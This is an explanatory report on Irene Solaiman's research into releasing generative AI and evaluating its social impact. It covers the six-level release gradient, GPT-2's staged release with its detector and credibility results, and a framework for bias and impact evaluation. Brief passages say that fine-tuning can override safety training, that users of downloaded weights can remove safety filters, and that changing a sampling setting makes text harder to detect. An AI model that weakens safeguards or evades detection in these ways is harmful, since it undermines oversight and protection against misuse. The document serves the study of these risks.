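# Irene Solaiman and Hugging Face on evaluating generative AI's social impact before release

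## What "before release" means: the question and the six levels of release

Irene Solaiman is an AI policy researcher who has worked, first at OpenAI and then at Hugging Face, on how developers should release generative AI models and how anyone can find out what effects those models have on society. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. The same language model can correct a student's grammar, translate a letter or write phishing emails. Drug testers know what to look for because a new drug reaches its regulator with an intended use, but a general-purpose model has no such use when its training ends. What can its developer or anyone else know about its effects on society before people have access to it?

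A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model reproduces patterns in a large body of data, and the resulting values are called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data to change what the model does. A base system is a model together with its components, such as the training data, before anyone has chosen an application for it. An evaluation can be any systematic study of a system, from a score on a fixed set of questions to interviews with the people it affects. Social impact means a system's effect on people and society over any period, so it includes both an insulting answer today and a slow change in how people find work.

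In 2019 Solaiman was a researcher and public policy manager at OpenAI, where she led the staged release of the language model GPT-2, according to Innovators Under 35's profile *Irene Solaiman* (2023). By 2023 she was global public policy director at Hugging Face. That year she published a scale of release methods in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) and co-led a framework for evaluating social impact. She was still publishing from the company in 2025. Her Hugging Face profile page lists policy posts and papers but no job title, and it is unclear whether she holds the same post in late 2026.

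Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) reports that the site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The company has a clear interest in openness, because a model that never leaves its developer's servers brings the site no uploads or downloads. Hugging Face also funded Solaiman's 2023 paper, which is a reason to look closely at how she treats the case for closed release, though she discusses it at length.

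On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times revenue. Huang, who runs Nvidia, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the deal would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia has a stake in open models because people who run downloaded models need chips, which Nvidia sells.

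### Components and levels

The word "release" suggests a single act, after which a private thing is public. Solaiman begins by taking this apart. A developer has many things that it could release, and she sorts them into three overlapping groups:

- **The model itself** means the weights, and the ability to query the model, adapt it or otherwise examine it.
- **Components for risk analysis** include the training and fine-tuning data, the record of how the developer chose and collected them, information about the workers who helped to adapt the model, and the results of any evaluations of the base model.
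- **Components for replication** include a technical paper on the training process, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements logged during training.

Developers hold back the material for risk analysis because of concerns about privacy, consent and intellectual property. With the replication material, they worry about competition and misuse, since a stranger with the code can adapt it to harmful ends. The two groups overlap considerably, because nobody can rebuild a model exactly without its original training data, which Solaiman classes as material for risk analysis.

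Developers therefore also choose whether to release the evidence about a model. A company can publish the weights but withhold its test results, or publish results for a model that no outsider can access. With closed systems, the public may see only samples the developer has chosen. Solaiman mentions image generators whose developers showed only animals or human silhouettes, so nobody could judge from those pictures how the model depicts people.

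Her scale then ranks six ways of releasing a system, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and some samples | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step, with time between steps to study risks | GPT-2 from OpenAI |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window for sending requests and seeing outputs | Midjourney, an image generator |
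| Cloud-based or API | A programming interface through which other software can call the model | GPT-3 from OpenAI, in its original release |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
| Fully open | All components, with basic documentation | BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community |

The levels differ in what they let an evaluator do. Hosted access mostly allows simple probing, which means typing in prompts and reading the outputs. An API (application programming interface) allows more, sometimes including fine-tuning, and outsiders can use it to learn things that the developer has not published. For instance, people used testing software from the research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. The provider can log what users do and limit how many outputs they generate.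 Once people can download the weights, research becomes much more robust, but the developer can no longer easily track misuse, and users can weaken or remove the safety filters. Fully open release adds the training data and everything else.

At most of these levels, though by definition not the fully open one, a developer can gate a system by choosing who gets access, for example researchers who apply. Gating works best when the developer runs the servers and can revoke access. It is unreliable as a technical barrier for downloadable weights, because a researcher who has the file can send it to a colleague. Even with a hosted system, users can give others some access by sharing passwords or screens. Solaiman still considers gating a useful guardrail because it makes sharing harder.

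### Concentrated power against control of misuse

Solaiman lists six considerations for developers choosing among the levels. She says the main tension is between concentrated power and the control of misuse.

The argument from power is that only a few organisations have the data, computing infrastructure and commercial reach to build the most capable systems. If they also keep those systems to themselves, they decide how the systems behave and steer the whole field. Most of these organisations are in Western countries, while people across the world use their products, and they seldom employ the people AI harms most. The opposing concern is malicious use. People use generative models to make deepfakes, disinformation and illegal images, and a developer that gives up control of its model also gives up most of its means of stopping them.

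Neither withholding a model's weights nor publishing them fully achieves what advocates want. Withholding them doesn't make a developer safe, because some attacks require only the ability to send the model queries. A company that publishes a model still decides what goes into it, so openness seems to spread the power to use and examine a system more readily than the power to shape it.

The remaining considerations bear more directly on evaluation. Disparate performance means a system works better for some groups than for others. This is more likely when few perspectives went into building the system, and ways of measuring the problem depend on culture and context. Accountability is unsettled. In a survey Solaiman cites, about half of natural language processing researchers thought professionals should bear ethical responsibility for what others do with a released system. Developers also make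 value judgements whenever they limit what a model may produce. The safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion mainly blocked sexually explicit pictures and let through violence and gore, so someone had decided, perhaps without much reflection, that sexual content was worse.

Auditability concerns who can examine a system and how much access they need. Solaiman writes that some impacts may not be detectable before deployment, and that after deployment people may struggle to trace an impact back to a particular system. She cites a reference for this but ran no experiment of her own. Elsewhere in the paper, she writes that waiting for long-term evidence of the consequences of powerful, high-risk systems is infeasible. A developer that accepts both points has to choose a level of release on incomplete evidence and keep looking for impacts after release.

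One of Solaiman's examples suggests what early exposure can add. Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demo and withdrew the demo within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation. Many people probing a model at once can evidently expose a flaw very quickly. But this falls short of detecting a social impact, because three days of probing can reveal that a model will produce plausible falsehoods but very little about whether anyone would believe them.

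Solaiman also placed prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 on the scale according to how they were first released. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while larger ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Restriction became more common after GPT-2, and after 2021 the number of new systems, and of closed ones, rose sharply. She offers two explanations: powerful models need more care, and more large companies had become able to build and keep them. Her charts are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and her selection of systems was not exhaustive.

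The trend of larger models being closed no longer holds. Meta has since published the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, more than sixty times her dividing line. Chinese developers have also become major suppliers of open models, and their models make up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*.

### Where the scale strains

Five of the six levels describe how people can access a model at a given moment, such as whether they can download the weights, while staged release describes how that access changes over time. Solaiman's chart lists GPT-2 as "staged" because OpenAI first released it that way, though she notes that it might count as downloadable today. The step from downloadable to fully open is also inconsistent with the rest of the scale, because it concerns which components the developer releases rather than how people reach the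 model. A developer that kept its model behind an API but published all the training data would have no natural place on the scale. Solaiman concedes that the scale does not capture every detail of a release, which is reasonable for a first attempt.

In 2022, Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, with hosted access before the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began, so the developer lost control of the schedule before it had learned much. Solaiman concludes that developers need to guard against leaks between stages. She estimates that substantial research on the social aspects of a system takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years, so 12 days would have been too short even without a leak.

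A recent case has the same interval. The Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On Solaiman's definition, this was a staged release if Moonshot used the twelve days to study risks and prepare for them, but the dates alone don't show whether it did. Either way, the model's position on the scale changed between October and November.

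"Before release" therefore has at least two meanings: before outsiders can query the model, or before they can download it. An evaluation done between those two points comes after release in the first sense but before it in the second. The second threshold matters more for control, because a provider can shut down a server but cannot recall downloaded copies.

### From release to access

Two years after the gradient, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that the debate over open and closed models, including Solaiman's own scale, had been too narrow. They distinguished release, which determines whether a component is available, from access, which is what people need in practice to use it. The co-authors came from organisations with quite different outlooks, including Stanford University, the Center for AI Safety and EleutherAI, and not all of them endorse every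 part of the paper, according to a note on it.

They divide access along three axes. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers the software and skills a person needs to use the system, such as an interface, an API, and tools for fine-tuning. Utility covers what the system can do for people once it runs, including which languages it handles, whether it accepts images, and how long a text it can take in. The paper lists benefits and risks for each variable, and they tend to have the same cause. A good interface lets both doctors and criminals use a model without programming experience. Supporting another language helps its speakers, including attackers, in places that may have few people to monitor abuse.

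To test the idea, the paper compares the two open-weight and two closed-weight language models that led a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. All four models are now old and their prices are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word, that these models read and write.

| | Llama 3.1 405B (open weights) | DeepSeek v3 (open weights) | GPT-4 (closed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) |
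|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for running it oneself | 8 to 12 Nvidia H100s, about $200,000 to $300,000 | 8 Nvidia H200s, about $256,000 | Not possible | Not possible |
| API price per million output tokens | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Languages listed | 8 | More than 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Image input | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B were available to download, but a research group without $200,000 for chips, and more for servers, could do little with the full model on its own premises. It could rent machines or pay for an API, though Llama cost slightly more per output token through an API than the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek v3 was far cheaper than either. Smaller models need less hardware, and the authors mention one with eight billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek's work, that runs on a personal computer. All four large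 models had a chat interface and some form of API.

Solaiman and colleagues conclude that similar considerations apply to open and closed models. This seems right about reach, meaning how many people can use a model and for what, but less convincing about control. Although the fine-tuning row has four "yes" entries, the provider of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning and refuse it, whereas nobody can supervise a person who fine-tunes Llama in a private data centre. Solaiman and colleagues make this point when discussing local hosting. They also cite research in which fine-tuning overrode the safety training of closed models, so the provider's control has limits too. The comparison covers only documented access, because it draws on developers' documents and product pages rather than observation of people trying to use the models.

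The shift from release to access makes social impact harder to foresee, because access keeps changing as prices fall and other people build tools, even though the list of released components is fixed on the day of release. Solaiman and colleagues hold that general risk assessments cannot capture all the possible risks of a general-purpose system, and that safety is best assessed in the setting where people will use it. Their example is the deepfake application. Developers put a simple interface on image models, which gave people an easy way to make intimate pictures of others without consent. Minors were among both the users and the victims. Tests of the underlying model before its release could have shown that it was able to produce such pictures, but they could hardly have shown who would build the application or how many people would use it.

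## Staged release: what nine months with GPT-2 could and could not show

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions. The largest could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, and the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Over the next nine months it released the other three, while its own staff and four outside groups studied them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

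| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post announcing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a stronger detector |

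Each version of GPT-2 went straight from private to downloadable, so OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by type of access. The term "staged release" has since become looser. According to *Staged release*, a web post on the practice, for models available only through an API it generally means starting with a narrow release, such as a weaker version or a release to a small number of users.

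### The argument for going in steps

The case for releasing a model this way rests on three premises:

- What people learn from the smaller versions also holds for the larger ones.
- The time between steps yields evidence about harms and benefits.
- That evidence can change the decision about the next step.

If any of these is false, staged release is little more than a delay, though a delay can still be useful. Solaiman and colleagues hoped it would give other researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it reads.

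Much of the evidence was to come from four partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. The November report includes results from Cornell and Middlebury but describes the work at Oregon and Texas as still under way. Nine months was evidently too short for half of the partnerships to contribute findings to the final release decision.

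### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell surveys. In the first, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening lines, and a person picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) lists 125 people per group in its methods appendix. About 66% of readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. In its August announcement, OpenAI reported a wider gap from one group of readers, with 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the newspaper.

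Hand-picking stories imitates a propagandist who employs editors. Kreps and McCain ran a second survey to imitate one who wants to flood a website automatically, using a program that only removed stray material such as advertisements. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and 200 people per version each read one story. They rated it from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though the largest produced more stories with perfect scores (19 against 14).

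Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that they thought the story had no human author. However, the stories all started from one sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The surveys also measured only one step towards a social impact, because readers can rate a story as credible without changing their minds about anything.

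OpenAI said in November that the small gain over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the largest. This is a reasonable way to judge the added risk, but if a developer compares each model only with the last one it released, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. In August, in the same post that announced the release of the 774-million version, OpenAI had also written that such survey results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

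### Whether anyone could detect it

False text may do less harm if a website can find it and remove it. OpenAI's first detector was deliberately simple. It used the frequency of single words and word pairs to classify a text as written by GPT-2 or by a person. People had written half of the test texts, so guessing would score 50%. When GPT-2 sampled from all possible next words, the detector's accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest version of the model to 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 sampled from only the 40 most likely words, accuracy fell only from 97% to 93%. Anyone running the model could make its text harder to detect by changing this one setting.

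The stronger detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model built to analyze text rather than generate it. It was about 95% accurate, again on an even mix of human and synthetic text, with the synthetic half coming from the largest GPT-2. It needed roughly 70 words to pass 90%, and many social media posts are shorter than that. Detectors trained on text from a large version of GPT-2 also worked well on text from smaller versions, but those trained on a small version did worse on text from larger ones. This counts against the premise that what people learn from small models applies to large ones. OpenAI partly compensated for this problem by publishing samples from all four versions in May, so outsiders could study the largest model's text six months before they could download the model.

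An accuracy of 95% is also much less useful than it sounds. Suppose a website carries 10,000 texts, of which 1% are synthetic, and the detector errs 5% of the time on either kind. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 synthetic texts and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags are right, or about 16%. In general, if a share *p* of texts is synthetic and the detector is right with probability *a* on both kinds, the share of flagged texts that really are synthetic is

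*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

On OpenAI's balanced test *p* was one half, so this share equalled *a* and the problem was not visible. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 1% of the text were synthetic, between 91% and 99% of such a system's flags would be correct. In November OpenAI judged 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address. The same arithmetic applies to any detector of something rare, although the 2019 accuracy figures do not show how well detectors work on the models of 2026.

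Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built the fake-news generator Grover, argued that developers should release large generators because these are the best defence against their own output. The largest version of Grover could identify text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release helps defenders, but replied that it also makes the misuse possible and that no defence is impenetrable. Their experiments also weaken the claim that a generator is its own best detector, because RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity did. Defenders do need many samples of a generator's output, but a developer can supply those without releasing the weights.

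However, samples cannot show what the model will write after strangers fine-tune it. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writing and generated about 50 texts from each model. Keyword counts and topic clustering showed that the models had picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the ideology they were trained on. The group did not test whether the texts were persuasive. It ran them through Grover's detector, whose accuracy dropped steeply, though the sample was small. The detector almost never mistook human writing for synthetic, so the group thought that even one or two flagged texts per hundred from one network would justify suspicion.

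Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews also lowered the accuracy of one of OpenAI's own methods for detecting generated text to 76%. So tests of GPT-2 as OpenAI published it could not show what fine-tuned versions would do.

### What the bias probes found

OpenAI's staff also looked for bias by giving GPT-2 short openings and sorting at least 100 completions of each. GPT-2 usually made "the criminal" a man. Male victims in its completions were more often shot or beaten, while female victims more often suffered sexual or domestic abuse. It most often described a police suspect as white or black, and it associated the word "God" with Christianity. When the prompt was in Bangla, most replies were in English or mixed English with another script, and the Bangla it produced was often gibberish. OpenAI had filtered out documents that were less than half English before training.

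Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions, except that the 1.5-billion-parameter version produced Bangla and related languages more often. With 100 completions from each, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, so the probes could have missed a moderate difference. The finding is therefore weak evidence that a smaller model can stand in for a larger one. The results also depended on the exact words used. Solaiman and colleagues note that "lawbreaker" in place of "suspect" might give different results, and that nobody had a standard way to measure bias, which later researchers have tried to develop.

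### Watching for misuse

To learn whether anyone was actually misusing GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It sorted potential attackers into three tiers:

1. People with few skills and resources, who may act out of ideology or curiosity.
2. People with moderate programming skills who could build a harmful product, such as a tool for spam.
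3. Skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that states sponsor.

The monitors found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen nobody writing the code to do it.

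This is fair evidence about the first two tiers. It is very weak evidence about the third, which the report describes as the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, because such groups do not plan on public forums. OpenAI also said it could not devote significant resources to countering them, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2.

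The timing weakens the evidence further. The public had the 774-million-parameter version for about three months before the final decision and did not have the largest version, so monitors could only observe how people used the smaller models and what they said about the largest one. The nine months were therefore a poor test of the original worry about disinformation. GPT-2 did not set off a visible wave of abuse in 2019, but we cannot infer from this how much cheaper or more effective later models have made influence operations.

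### What would have stopped the release

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI tried to keep track of such efforts but mostly failed, because laboratories tend to keep their work private until they publish. Withholding a model does less for safety once others can build it. The report acknowledges that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy after OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions.

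OpenAI had also set no rule for when it would stop. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could plausibly change its plan. It did not say how much misuse, of what kind, or how low a detector's accuracy would have to be. In November it gave another reason for going ahead, to offer the AI community a test case of a complete staged release. Without a threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI based its decision on the evidence or would have gone ahead anyway. The report acknowledges that weighing harms against benefits before publication was difficult and calls for frameworks to do it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) later defined staged release so that the developer releases larger models only if it observes no meaningful misuse. That is clearer, though someone still has to decide what misuse is meaningful.

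*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), summarising a case study of GPT-2, notes that independent researchers find it harder to evaluate a model properly before its full release. OpenAI's partners could get access earlier, but they had to report on their work every four weeks, submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and get OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds, but either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

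*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that audits take place during a staged release, with a neutral "staged release board" choosing who got early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and a wider choice of auditors would probably uncover a wider range of uses. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) suggested a review board to develop shared norms for giving outside researchers access to models. A staged release board would address who collects the evidence, but it would not give the developer a reason to act on that evidence unless the board also had a say over the next step in the release.

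### The quarrel over GPT-2 in 2025

In March 2025 the press picked up a new account of this episode from OpenAI. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers should practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, in which it learns to make the next system safe by deploying the current one. The blogger thezvi quotes the same passage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized", so OpenAI seems to have softened its wording after publication.

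Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 report and formerly led policy research at OpenAI, publicly objected to the post. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes his reply that the company had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, exactly as its current philosophy recommends. He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the post treated concerns as alarmist unless backed by overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

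The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the history. In them, OpenAI justifies the delay by the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam, and uses findings from the smaller versions to decide about releasing the larger ones. It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. OpenAI could probably have released everything in February without visible disaster, but it didn't know that then, and the staged release was partly meant to find out. thezvi makes this point and adds that gradual deployment is valuable only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. He also credits OpenAI with keeping the ability to turn the model off, which is too generous, because it couldn't recall downloaded copies.

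Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI's present approach of gradual deployment works best when developers release models often and change little each time, but he doubted that successive systems would differ so little. If he is right, experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next, much as detectors trained on small versions of GPT-2 worked poorly on the larger ones.

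OpenAI's later experience gives some support to the case for learning from use. About two years after it opened its API in June 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse of its language models often took different forms from those it had feared most. Research before deployment had evidently led it to focus partly on the wrong kinds of misuse.

### A pause with a condition

In November 2026 Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. The pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which are filters that try to recognise harmful use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters were "not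 yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic separately decided to delay the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this delay was not a response to any security incident.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and looked for signs of harm along the way, whereas Anthropic is holding its models back until a safeguard works. A developer can test a filter before release, without waiting for an attacker to appear on a forum. Anthropic's approach works only while the weights stay private. It is also narrow, because a better misuse filter would not show whether a model treats groups of people differently or slowly changes how people work.

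Anthropic also sets the standard and judges when it has met it, and the passage Johnson quotes contains no figure. Amodei wants the law to go further. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and requiring testing by government agencies or organisations they license. In the meantime, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They can see far more than OpenAI's partners could in 2019, but Anthropic chose to let them in, whereas under the 2021 proposal a neutral board would have decided who got access.

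## What can be measured in a model without a use, and what cannot

In 2023 Solaiman and about thirty co-authors tried to write the common guide that OpenAI's staff had lacked when they tested GPT-2 for bias. They held two workshops with thirty experts, ran a session at that year's FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and spent a year reviewing the literature. They revised the framework in 2024. In December 2025 Oxford University Press published a handbook chapter based on it, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2025).

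Two of the co-authors, Gohar and Talat (2025), also wrote a short summary under the framework's original title, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They explain that the group concentrated on "active, measurable, harmful impacts" and covered text, images, video, audio and combinations of these. The framework describes what evaluators should look for, which methods exist and where those methods fail, but it contains no new test.

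### Two lists

One list covers base systems, which have no application yet, and has seven categories.

| Category | What evaluators measure | One method |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Whether outputs stereotype or demean groups of people | Compare how probable the model makes a stereotype and a near-identical sentence about another group |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Which values the outputs favour, and how much hateful or violent material they contain | Run the outputs through software that scores toxicity |
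| Disparate performance | Whether the system works better for some groups than for others | Set the same tasks in several languages or dialects and report each result separately |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | Run a tracking program such as CodeCarbon during training |
| Privacy and data protection | Whether the model reveals personal details from its training data | Let people check, with a tool such as ProPILE, whether prompts draw out their own details |
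| Financial costs | The price of building, hosting and using the system | Multiply hours of computing by the hourly rate |
| Data and content moderation labour | The pay and conditions of people who label data and screen outputs | Compare them with a standard such as the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork Principles |

Anyone who can query a model can test it for stereotypes or uneven performance. For energy, spending and labour, most of the evidence is in the developer's own records. Gohar and Talat complain of poor documentation in every category. By the day of release, the training run has already emitted its carbon and the moderators have already read the violent material, so an evaluator is recording these impacts rather than predicting them.

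The other list covers people and society.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and autonomy | Whether people can still trust what they read and see; leaning too heavily on a system's answers; privacy and people's sense of who they are |
| Inequality, marginalisation and violence | Community erasure; long-term marginalisation through exclusion or unwanted inclusion; abusive or violent content |
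| Concentration of authority | Militarisation, surveillance and weapons; imposing norms and values |
| Labour and creativity | Intellectual property and ownership; the economy and the labour market |
| Ecosystem and environment | Widening resource gaps; environmental impacts |

The lists connect because many of the societal categories involve repeating a base measurement once the system is in a particular setting. Safety filters, for example, often remove harmless text in which marginalised groups talk about themselves. Evaluators should therefore repeat the disparate-performance tests after a developer adds a filter, and a drop in performance for one group may be a sign of what the framework calls community erasure. The tests should also be repeated when someone adapts the model for a high-risk task such as medical advice. The lists also connect because high training costs widen the gap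 between companies and universities, and a model that memorises its training data creates both privacy and copyright problems.

None of the framework's seven base categories covers tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, even though a developer can run such tests on a base model. The framework mentions these tests under "concentration of authority" instead.

### An average that hides a group

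A base measurement can reveal disparities in performance that an average conceals. Suppose a model answers 92%, 88% and 60% of questions correctly for three equally sized groups of users. Its average accuracy of 80% may look acceptable, but the ratio of the worst group's accuracy to the best group's is only 0.60/0.92, or about 0.65.

The ratio can also mislead. If the developer made the model worse for the two better-served groups, so that accuracy for both fell to 75%, the ratio would rise to 0.80 even though accuracy had not improved for any group. Evaluators need each group's accuracy alongside any single figure, and the framework recommends breaking results down this way.

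The number of groups soon becomes too large for the available data. People differ in several ways at once, and a model might do badly for older women who speak a regional dialect even if it does well for older people, women and dialect speakers separately. Four attributes with five values each make 625 groups, so even a fairly large test of 5,000 questions has only eight questions per group.

Eight questions per group is far too few. If the model were exactly 80% accurate for every one of the 625 groups, chance alone would leave about 35 of them with four correct answers or fewer. An evaluator would see dozens of groups that appeared to be served badly and could not tell them from a group that really was. Estimating each group's accuracy to within five percentage points would take roughly 250 questions per group, or more than 150,000 in total. In practice, the smallest groups also have the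 least data, so the estimates are least certain for the groups evaluators have most reason to worry about.

### Emissions and stereotypes

The argument for testing base systems is that evaluators can measure some properties of a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and that those properties affect how much harm it does later. Developers should therefore measure them before release, while they can still change the model or hold it back. Early measurement is clearly possible, but how well the results predict later harm depends on the property.

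A developer can estimate training emissions knowing almost nothing about how the model will be used, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate regardless. The developer multiplies the electricity used in training by the carbon intensity of the grid. A run that used 1,000 megawatt-hours would emit 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that produces 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 700 tonnes on one that produces 700. Researchers still disagree about what to count, such as the manufacture of the chips, and equipment makers publish too little for a good estimate. Emissions from use are even harder to estimate before release, because a developer can measure the energy needed to generate one image but not how many images people will want.

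The meaning of a stereotype depends much more on where people encounter it. Early tests in other languages often translated English ones, as if everyone held the same prejudices. Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on the framework, built *SHADES*, a dataset that avoids this assumption. They recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages, who wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. The team translated these into English and then into the other languages, and the speakers marked where people would recognise each one. The dataset holds 304 stereotypes from 37 regions. For instance, speakers marked "good kids don't cry" as a stereotype in France, India and Brazil, but not in Britain or the United States.

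For base models, Mitchell and colleagues compare each stereotype with a contrasting sentence. The bias score is

(1/|*S*|) log *P*(*S* | *B*) − (1/|*C*|) log *P*(*C* | *B*),

where *B* is the opening that both sentences share, *S* and *C* are the parts where they differ, and |*S*| and |*C*| are the lengths of those parts in tokens. A positive score means the model leans towards the stereotype. Take "nail polish is for girls" and the contrast "nail polish is for boys". If the model gives "girls" a probability of 0.30 and "boys" 0.20, and each word is one token, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. The highest average in their comparison of two model families on gender stereotypes was 0.43, for the largest Qwen2 model on stereotypes about women in Chinese. On stereotypes about men in Chinese, Llama 3 averaged −0.11, a slight lean the other way.

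They also asked chat models to answer yes or no. Bloomz was among the models that most often said no when asked whether they agreed with a stereotype. But it also often said no when asked whether it disagreed, which amounts to agreement. A model that tends to say no would produce both results. None of the models gave meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi, so the test failed in several languages that English-centred evaluation had already neglected.

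It is also hard to swap one group for another without changing anything else in the sentence. In "working women can't be good mothers", replacing "women" means replacing "mothers" too. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) reused the SHADES sentences and had to discard those where the wording depended on the group or the word order did not fit, which left 194 of the 304 in English and 158 in Chinese.

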